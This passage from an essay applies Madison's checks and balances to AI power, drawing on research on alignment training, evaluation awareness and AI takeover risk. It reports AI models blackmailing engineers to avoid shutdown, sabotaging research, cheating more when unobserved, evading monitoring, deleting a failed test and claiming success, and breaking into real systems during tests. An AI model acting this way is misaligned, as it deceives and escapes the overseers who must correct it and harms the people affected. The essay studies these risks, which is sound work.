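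In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later proposed securing them by enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so consistently that later generations would be afraid to break one, in case other contracts their own society relied on began to fail. People would then rely on the AIs' strength instead of their own. Other AIs would stop a thief, which raises d, and the thief would lose its dealings with them, which raises V.

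Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, at first doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful AIs. She partly changed her mind when she noticed that she had been imagining one strong AI dealing with one weak person. Law involves a large group whose members have all committed to side with the victim, so an AI that robbed a weak person would face the rest of the group.

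Grace gave two reasons why such a group might hold together without human feelings. Anyone who wants it to turn on a minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and each potential recruit has good reason to report the plot. If the plot succeeded, its members would belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing its weakest members, and many of them could be next. Compassion and conformity may also help keep human law stable, and AIs might have less of both. To see how much compassion contributes, Grace considered people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law still protected them a good deal, but said she had not looked into it closely.

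Grace still worried that an AI stronger than all the others combined could ignore the law, and that a handful of dominant AIs could conspire more easily than millions could. She also thought a clear dividing line between people and AIs would be dangerous. If every AI expected the others to side with AIs against people, they would hardly need to conspire, and they could treat robbing humans as a special case that threatened no AI. She therefore thought people would be safer among many kinds of AIs and human-machine mixtures, and that giving people and AIs separate laws would be a terrible idea. Hanson likewise advised people to live among AIs and to settle disputes between the two groups through the same institutions as disputes within each group.

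In a second reply, Grace compared law with values. She agreed that an AI that wanted people to flourish would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them, but she doubted that most people could tell whether they had one. To judge whether an agent is pursuing good ends, an observer has to redo its calculations and trust its information, whereas checking whether it followed a simple rule is much easier. Societies already hold companies to rules for this reason, since an inspector can find out whether a firm gives its workers breaks but not whether it sincerely values their welfare. Grace made an exception for a single AI that almost immediately takes control of everything, in which case she thought values were probably the thing to work on.

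Her exception matches Yudkowsky's reason for putting values first. It also points to a limit on her case for rules, because catching an AI in a violation helps only if someone can act on it.

### Whether AIs could leave people out

Hanson's argument fails if AIs can rob people and still respect one another's property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they could easily do this. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and an AI that took human property would probably not alarm other AIs either. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the human residents would take over, but the mice would predictably lose their power before long. AIs that could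 inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted, would not need to judge one another's honesty by how they treated people.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive sides with Hanson and uses Alaska as an example. The state's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but guive thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. Similarly, a man selling ice cream on a beach keeps his ice cream even though Amazon is vastly better organised than he is.

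The disagreement comes down to how much of its standing with other AIs a robber would lose. Suppose that an AI's dealings with people are worth 1 to it, its dealings with other AIs are worth 1,000, and robbing people would cost it a share s of the latter. Then

V = 1 + 1,000 × s

With the table's other figures for the stronger agent, robbery is no longer worthwhile once s reaches 8.4%. A modest suspicion among the other AIs would therefore protect people if AIs gain a great deal from trading with one another. If the other AIs regard people as the farmer regards the hen, s is close to zero and people have almost no protection.

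To keep s low, AIs would need a rule that excluded people and that they trusted not to exclude them later. Guive considers three possibilities. A single AI might dominate everyone and need no law, most likely after a sudden burst of self-improvement in AI software, which Guive considers 5–10% likely. AIs might also recognise only the rights of agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Guive doubts this because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs would still have to judge one another largely by past behaviour, and a jointly built AI could contain a hidden back door. Finally, AIs might side with one another simply because they are AIs. Guive thinks that most natural divisions do not lead to war, but that denying AIs any rights would make this one more dangerous by giving them a common grievance.

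The historical evidence is mixed. Guive points out that under British rule some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, by contrast, colonists killed many of the island's long-isolated people and removed the survivors. Guive concludes that people have most to fear from a sudden encounter with a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs.

The removal of the Cherokees is a harder case for this view, because it did not follow a sudden encounter. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, and its earlier policy of encouraging them to adopt modern farming had gone well. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. According to guive, this harmed Americans too, because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers and the wars with them grew worse. But white Americans went on relying on one another's deeds and contracts much as before, because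 they could take Cherokee land without making their own property less secure.

AIs would find such a line harder to draw if they and people owned shares in the same companies, held the same currency and used the same courts. Seizing human assets would then damage their own. But AIs might not need to break the law to ruin people. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* suggested that a little hyperinflation could wipe out human savings. The reader also imagined trillions of AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, with subsidies only for those who already needed to breathe it. Hanson's retirees would be safe from theft, but they would also need some say in what the laws were.

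### Why governments need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their say over governments and markets without any AI robbing or attacking them. Voting and consumer choice are visible sources of that influence, but the paper suggests that these institutions' dependence on people to run them may matter more. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it, officials to carry out its decisions, and a public that obeys most laws without constant force. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

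AI could remove these needs one after another. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that replacing workers could shrink the payroll taxes that help to fund public services, because existing tax systems do not treat AIs as taxable persons. A government could make up the difference by taxing AI profits, but it would then have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content. It would not need to win over automated police and soldiers, which might be able to predict a protest and shut it down before it grew. In the inequality, V falls as people's work loses value, and d falls as they lose the means to resist.

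Competition could produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that automates slowly may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result in which people remain rich but control less and less of what happens. In the extreme result, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

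Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between markets, governments and culture can harm people as easily as protect them, so the three may not check one another as a reader of Madison might hope. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people depend on its money instead of funding it with their taxes, which gives the government a hold over them.

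The closest real examples are rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of the oil money on keeping most citizens fairly comfortable, while giving them little say. Those two countries are better evidence for the milder result.

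### Employees who refuse orders

Institutions also depend on the consent of the people inside them. Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025), an essay on adapting democracy to AI, calls this one of society's "implicit guardrails" because it does not come from any constitution. Employees who receive an unethical order can refuse it, resign or tell a reporter, and leaders who expect this may never give the order. One of the essay's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in 1983 who judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. The essay describes this, inexactly, as refusing to launch nuclear weapons at the United States.

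Automation could weaken this restraint. Suppose that an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 people, and that each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the order has about an 8% chance of succeeding (0.95⁵⁰). If AI does most of the work and the order needs only three people, that chance rises to about 86% (0.95³). The chance of stopping the order falls from 92% to 14% without any change in the law or in people's willingness to refuse. Real employees take cues from colleagues and superiors rather than deciding independently, so the 92% is probably too optimistic. Fisher writes that soldiers rarely agree to fire on civilians, but armies have done it many times.

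Many of Madison's structural constraints also rely on people like these. A court can rule against a president, but the ruling has no effect unless officials act on it. Fisher makes a similar point about committees that oversee powerful AI. Today a worker can go around a manager and tell the committee what is happening, but an AI loyal only to its user would not do this. A country could therefore keep all its courts and committees and still lose much of its protection, especially if one faction controlled the obedient AIs.

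Refusal is partly a moral restraint, since people refuse out of conscience as well as fear of the law or of damage to their reputation. Fisher worries about AIs that do whatever their users ask. Developers could train AIs to refuse some orders, but safety would then depend on the AIs' values and on who could change those values.

Rulers have sometimes destroyed the people they depended on. Fisher's example is the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population. This crippled their own ability to fight, and they lost to a Vietnamese invasion. The regime suffered for what it had done, but too late to help its victims.

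### How long people might stay needed

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Kulveit and colleagues give too little attention to voters. If AI takes most jobs, the people who lose them will be far too numerous for politicians to ignore, and they can vote themselves large transfers of money. They would then still be the economy's main customers, so companies run by AI would keep making what people want.

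Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. In the original theory of the rentier state, the income comes from outside the domestic economy, and only a few citizens help collect it. A Gulf state owns its oil and does not have to tax anyone to profit from it. But if citizens own the AIs, the government has to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to halt production. Norway has a great deal of oil, yet its government is responsive, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to its reliance on voters' consent and on private companies' help in extracting the oil.

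This is a good answer to the claim that a government funded by taxes on AI would have little reason to represent its citizens. The answer is weaker for citizens who own no AI, because only owners could withhold the taxes. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely. They argue that even if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could have the government regulate or expropriate it, since politicians need a majority to stay in office. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise answers fears of disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Both replies assume that governments will keep obeying election results, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, so its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that a government with a windfall will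 create them.

Goldstein and Salib also discuss what would happen if people could no longer revolt. They draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a threat of revolution. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the poor would expect it to break that promise once the threat had passed. Giving the poor the vote is more credible because it is hard to take back. If revolution were impossible, the elite would have no special reason to offer anything.

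Goldstein and Salib answer that the chance may not fall to zero, since new technology could put powerful weapons in ordinary citizens' hands, and AIs with their own goals might also make demands on leaders. But cheap weapons of mass destruction would be a terrible basis for political influence, and AIs that demanded public money might compete with people for it. The model itself gives more reason for hope, because most people in democracies can already vote, and taking the vote away would require broad consent or a coup. However, automation makes a coup easier if the machines that replace soldiers never refuse orders.

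People might also resist before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would put up no serious opposition. People act on what they expect to happen. Depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could set off conflict while they still have power to use. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, but predicts that competitors will displace the companies and governments that hold out. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people resist in many countries at once, which would be much harder to organise than a protest in one.

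AIs may also continue to need human institutions for a long time. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that even superintelligent AIs will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. Guive points out that AIs' abilities are uneven, so a model can surpass every human at some tasks while struggling with others that most people find easy. AIs would therefore have reason, for a while, to work alongside people and use human property law. By the time they no longer needed human labour, their wealth would depend on a legal system descended from the human one.

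Salib and Goldstein propose to strengthen this dependence in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law people and AIs are likely to find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would be costly for both. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, the two sides could carry out many small trades and would have a reason to protect the trades still to come. Suppose that each round of trade is worth v to an AI, and that there is a probability k of another round after it. Then

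V = v / (1 − k)

With v = 2 and k = 0.9, V is 20, the same as for the human ruler in the table. If the AI expects to be able to do without people soon, k might fall to 0.5 and V to 4, even though today's trade is worth as much as before. An AI might therefore turn on people while it still found them useful.

Guive objects that this proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. They might want to even if they were better than people at everything, because an AI whose time was very valuable could gain by leaving lesser tasks to people. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in *Liberalism Forever* that this no longer holds if the scarce resources that limit AI labour, such as energy, are also what people need to live. To be worth hiring, each person would then have to produce more than an AI could with the same resources.

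Dependence that lasted only ten or twenty years could still be valuable if people used it to obtain protections that outlast it. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so, and Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to improve their oversight before the government has automated everything else. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up wealth and power that its rivals may take. Countries could avoid some of that loss by agreeing on limits with each other, but they would need to do so while their governments still had reason to listen to the people asking for limits.

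## Values that can be trained and tested

Madison planned for bad officials because he could not remake human character, but AI developers can train a model's character. They can also examine a model in ways nobody could examine a senator. They can put it through the same temptation thousands of times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and inspect its internal activity as it decides.

This could weaken the case for relying on structure. Checks are worth having while q × e × L exceeds c, and Madison could do little to change q, the chance that an agent is bad. If developers can make q low enough and confirm it, checks will no longer be worth having. With the earlier illustrative figures, that happens once q falls below 1%.

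How much a test confirms depends on how many bad agents would pass it. Call that share a, and suppose that every good agent passes. The chance that an agent is bad even though it has passed is then

q × a / (q × a + 1 − q)

Suppose q, the chance that the AI is bad, starts at 2%. If only one bad AI in ten would pass the test, a pass cuts q to 0.2%, and the checks are no longer worthwhile. If half would pass, q falls to about 1%, where the benefits and drawbacks of checks are roughly equal. If all would pass, q stays at 2% because a pass gives the developer no information.

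So training has to produce the values that developers intend, and those values have to persist in unfamiliar situations and as the AI gains power. Tests also have to tell good values from good behaviour under test, or a will be close to 1. (Whether an AI with good values would still need checks is a separate question.)

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes did serious harm to protect themselves or their goals. For example, a model might discover that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, and threaten to reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

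The researchers mostly blame a gap in the model's safety training. That training was nearly all conversations, while the tests had the model acting on its own with email and other tools. They think it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behavior may have been tied partly to that name.

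They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
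| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very like the tests, made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also explained the action worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although the AI in them faces no temptation and has no tools to misuse. Their quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training.

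The advice examples also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Training on the test had raised a, the share of bad AIs that would pass, without changing q much.

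The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The constitution mainly describes character, so it resembles Madison's hope for virtuous rulers more than his system of rival offices. Together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not written around blackmail, and many portrayed ordinary difficult conversations, so the models had applied what they learned to a quite different situation. But a model that resorts to blackmail in 19% of such cases is still far from trustworthy.

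The improvement survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly gentle test because the tasks were meant to make the model harmless. It doesn't show that the values would survive long training on tasks that reward high scores, where reward-seeking seems to grow. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

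Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. This should worry anyone relying on such training, because a model can apparently learn a description of a good character without fully accepting it as a description of itself.

### How far the training carries

One reason for these mixed results is that many different values can produce the same good behaviour. An AI might decline to blackmail an engineer because it respects people, because it follows rules, or because it expects to be caught. Examples of it declining are consistent with all three reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that this is a practical problem. They first trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour.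 The models adopted different values. Developers can use this to steer a model towards the values they want, if they know which documents will have that effect.

Removing bad behaviour can be equally indirect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Gemini's developers train it partly on answers written by another model, the teacher. Deleting the answers that show a bad trait is the natural remedy, but it often works poorly. Deleting some small sets of questions from the training data did not remove the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer them did. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the data pass such a trait on to Gemini.

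Developers are better at correcting faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods took about half an hour on one computer chip and outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of the ten faults already had a public test, and Anthropic notes that the study did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

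Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internals, wrote more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older models and found that some training carried over well and some did not, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Lindsey was offering a judgment rather than an experimental result, in a post explaining why the team's work is needed, but Anthropic has little to gain from exaggerating the weakness of its own training.

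### Good values and good behaviour under test

Some AI models now seem able to behave better when they know they are being tested, as an official might put the books in order before an announced audit. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that it could complete by cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The blogger did the work in a couple of days and called it tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

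Peralice also ran the model on a wider set of tasks and at first wrongly thought it almost never cheated. When the automated grader had marked a solution as cheating, the model's explanation made the grader look mistaken, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported what its code did.

Researchers can look inside a model and find awareness of a test that the model never mentions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's investigators did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, they found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. No one vetting a human candidate has evidence of this kind. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made the model behave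 better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

Inspection is also becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each misses things. These methods may miss the same things, since an AI that can recognise one kind of test may well recognise the others.

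The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the underlying science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that when a company reports good scores, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on the tests. Nobody therefore has a trustworthy estimate of *a* in the formula.

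### Why the risk looked low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through bad values of their own. Part of the argument was that severe hidden misalignment across most of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company had trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Another part was that the models were probably not concealing any strong abilities.

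The evaluation group METR reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says that nothing was removed and that the conclusions did not change.

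This result is disappointing for people who put their faith in values. After years of work on training and testing, outside reviewers' best reason for calm was that the models could not do very much harm, which concerns L rather than q. The result does not favour Madison's side much either, because Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited ability is also a poor safeguard, because the companies are spending enormous sums to make their models more capable.

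### How people judge rulers

Voters cannot observe a candidate's values directly either, so they judge by track record, reputation, and how the candidate handled smaller responsibilities. All of these have counterparts for AI, which are in some respects better.

An AI's track record can be very large. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It found four incidents and nothing else as serious. No electorate has had so full a record of anyone's conduct, but a search of that record can miss serious incidents, as an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts did with one of the four.

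Records of everyday work can also reveal misconduct too minor to make the news. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. A manager would hesitate to promote an employee who did this.

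As with Bostrom's pi calculator, though, a good record under supervision is weak evidence of good values. Better checks make it harder to infer from an agent's good behaviour what it would do without them. The record also belongs to one model. A senator who runs for president is still the same person, but developers replace their models every few months, and each new one has had different training.

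Reputation depends on people who knew the candidate before there was anything to gain by impressing them. It is very hard for a person to keep up a false front for thirty years around relatives and rivals, but nobody knows how hard it is for an AI. Some people who work closely with AI systems think well of them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered whether he would choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what an average human would. He thought it would be a close call and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about future models.

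Giving someone small responsibilities before large ones is probably the most useful of the three methods. A mayor who runs a city honestly may become a governor. Each post shows how the person handles its temptations, but an official who refused a $10,000 bribe might still accept $10 million. Developers also extend an AI's access in stages, but they usually give the larger responsibilities to a newer and more capable model, so the power and the character change at the same time. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges as a limitation that a model's tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

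The comparison with human officials fails at the highest level of power. Thousands of people have held great power, and their record gives voters some idea of what to expect from the next one. No AI has ever held power that people could not take back. A developer can only simulate that situation, and an AI capable of running a country could probably recognize the simulation. Actually giving an AI that power would show how it behaves, but nobody could reverse the decision if the AI failed.

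*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests working on this directly by training an AI on decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world given the chance. It warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. An AI that had practised on many imaginary chances to seize power might also mistake a real one for another exercise. The security tests illustrate this danger. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them on the open internet, and the systems they broke into were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and a separate incident in British government testing partly to poor security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Under its constitution,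 Claude should act as though the consequences may be real, which is good advice but helps only if training makes the model follow it.

### Whether citizens have to prove their motives

People do not have to prove their good motives before they vote, sign contracts or serve on juries, and the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it would be unfair to demand such proof from AIs. They start from the American political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full member of society needs the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what makes one's own life go well. They argue that an AI could in principle have both capacities without having any feelings. They do not think that today's systems qualify, or that future ones will unless somebody deliberately designs them to.

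For Rawls, having a sense of justice means acting from principles of justice and not just in accordance with them. He wanted to exclude the citizen who obeys while it is convenient but is ready to defect when the balance of power shifts. That citizen closely resembles the AI that developers fear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret Rawls's standard as a matter of reliability, although it may seem to require an inner life. On their reading, an agent meets the standard if it would keep to the principles across the full range of political circumstances, including those where it would gain by breaking them.

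Rawls assumed this of citizens and never asked them to demonstrate it. Immanuel Kant had argued that people cannot be certain of their own motives, let alone anyone else's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that AIs might do better than people. Designers could make an AI's commitment sturdier, and researchers could test it, for instance by placing the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Researchers could also alter the activity inside a model to find out whether a principle was driving its decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise such a test, which is the main problem for a developer deciding what to release next month, but they set it aside because they are arguing about what is possible in principle.

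Their fairness argument is persuasive about whether an AI could count as a member of society with claims of its own, but much less persuasive about power. Society can take a citizen's motives on trust because one dishonest citizen can do only limited damage, which police, courts and neighbours can usually deal with. It already asks more of people in stronger positions. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment without accusing either signatory of theft, and Madison's president faces impeachment and re-election even if nobody has shown that he is dishonest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect the differences between artificial and human persons to change what each owes the other, and do not claim that the two should be treated the same. A large difference in power would surely matter here.

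Testing values across the full range of political circumstances becomes harder as power grows. An ordinary citizen can be in the minority or the majority, but a very powerful AI could also be able to ignore everybody else. No one can safely test its values in that situation.

Copying makes the presumption of good faith riskier still. If 100 citizens each have an independent 2% chance of being bad, and the harm equals the square of the number of bad ones because they can work together, the expected harm is about 6. If the 100 are instead copies of one AI model that has a 2% chance of being bad, the expected number of bad agents is still two, but the copies are either all good or all bad, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 100² = 200. The citizens will nearly always include a large majority of decent people who can restrain the others, but if the model is bad, there will be no good copies to do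 so.

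## Whether a well-meaning AI would still need checks

Suppose training produced an AI that wanted what was good for people and would keep wanting it in every situation. Madison's second conditional implies that such an AI could govern without external or internal controls. His case for restraining men does not depend on this claim, but AI developers need to know whether it is true, since some of them hope to build an AI with angelic motives.

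### What angels would quarrel about

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) argued against Madison's first conditional, that angels would need no government. Kavka pointed out that many people share Madison's assumption that government is needed only to remedy bad conduct. Marxists expect the state to wither away once communism has improved human character, and libertarians think that government's only proper job is to stop people from violating one another's rights.

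Kavka defined a government as a group that claims the sole right to use force in a society and has enough power to back up the claim. His angels never act immorally, but they have limited, fallible minds. He also planned to attack the second conditional, in a book called *Governing Angels*, but he died in 1994 before finishing it. His reasons for thinking that angels need a government apply fairly well to angels who run one.

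The simplest reason a well-meaning AI would still need checks is that it could make mistakes. A doctor with perfect motives can kill a patient because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples. A well-meaning AI could make the same kind of mistake in thousands of hospitals on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions, and better motives would fix only the first of these.

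The rule for weighing checks covers honest mistakes as well as bad motives, so perfect motives lower q without bringing it to zero. They also change which checks are worth having. A fine doesn't help an official who is sincerely mistaken and already trying hard, but a second opinion, a delay or a right of appeal might. A presidential veto would be useful even among angels, because a well-meaning legislature can pass a bad bill, but setting officials' ambitions against each other would not.

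Kavka also argued from disagreement. Two honest, fair-minded people can reach different conclusions about what justice requires, or apply the same principle differently to a particular case. Each then blamelessly believes that the other is about to do something wrong. Kavka doubted that discussion could always settle such disputes. Suppose most angels value a peaceful settlement above getting their way, but a few rank some other moral principle higher and settle only on their own terms. Those few win every dispute with a compromiser. If newcomers copy whatever succeeds, refusal to compromise spreads until the uncompromising mostly face one another and their disputes go unresolved and grow worse.

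Kavka adapted this reasoning from Richard Dawkins's account of how animals that accept favours without returning them can drive out animals that help everybody. Angels who refuse to compromise only with those who have refused them can also take over a population, but Kavka thought the population might alternate between the two patterns over a very long time. A government can end the dispute by making everyone comply, and it also assures each side that the other will keep the bargain.

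Defenders of anarchism reply that people who refuse every compromise, so firmly that others need a police force to stop them, are hardly angels. Baseball players and clubs who honestly disagree about a fair salary, for example, let an arbitrator decide. Kavka answered that an angel who ranks some other value above agreement would either not promise to accept the arbitrator's decision or break the promise when enough was at stake. Many conscientious people seem to think this way about abortion or war.

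A developer could build a well-meaning AI that doesn't compromise, so it matters less for AI whether an uncompromising angel is a contradiction. Customers might prefer such an AI because it would win more disputes for them. If they bought more copies of it, the disposition would spread much as Kavka described. Human institutions could have a similar problem if angels ran them. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan expected political office to attract whoever values power most, and among angels that would probably be whoever felt surest of being right.

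A single AI with power over everybody would have to take sides in moral disagreements. Suppose it ran a country's hospitals and sincerely concluded that they should spend almost nothing on patients over eighty, because the same money would save more years of life if spent on the young. Some thoughtful people would agree, but others would want a way to overrule it, even if they never doubted its motives.

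Good agents can also fail to coordinate. Rawls argued that people with a strong sense of justice want to do their share if others do theirs, but may hold back when they cannot tell whether others will. Enforced rules give them that assurance. AIs might find it easier to verify one another's intentions, but they would still have trouble if each could act alone. For example, suppose ten well-meaning AIs study whether to release a genetically altered mosquito. The release would do more harm than good, but each AI has an independent 5% chance of concluding the opposite. If any one of them can release it, the chance that this happens is

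1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Suppose ten well-meaning AIs could each take a harmful action alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one would take it is about 40%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Requiring two AIs to agree before either acts would cut the chance to about 9%. If the ten were copies that always made the same mistake, the chance would be 5% with or without the rule, so only a check by someone else could reduce it.

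Madison's claim that a government of angels would need no controls is therefore false if the angels can be wrong. The case for checks does weaken as the AI becomes wiser than the people checking it, because they will then block more good decisions for each bad one they catch.

### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would object to uncontrolled rule by angels even if they never made a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an idea of freedom that he traced to ancient Rome. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life is still unfree, because the master could withdraw permission at any time. Pettit held that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of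 the people affected.

On this view, a benevolent AI that could overrule anyone would make people unfree as soon as it gained that power, even if it never used it. Its good values would not prevent this, because they are part of the will that people would depend on. Dependence can also change how people behave. A town that relied on an AI for its water might hesitate to criticise it, no matter how often the AI told residents it didn't mind.

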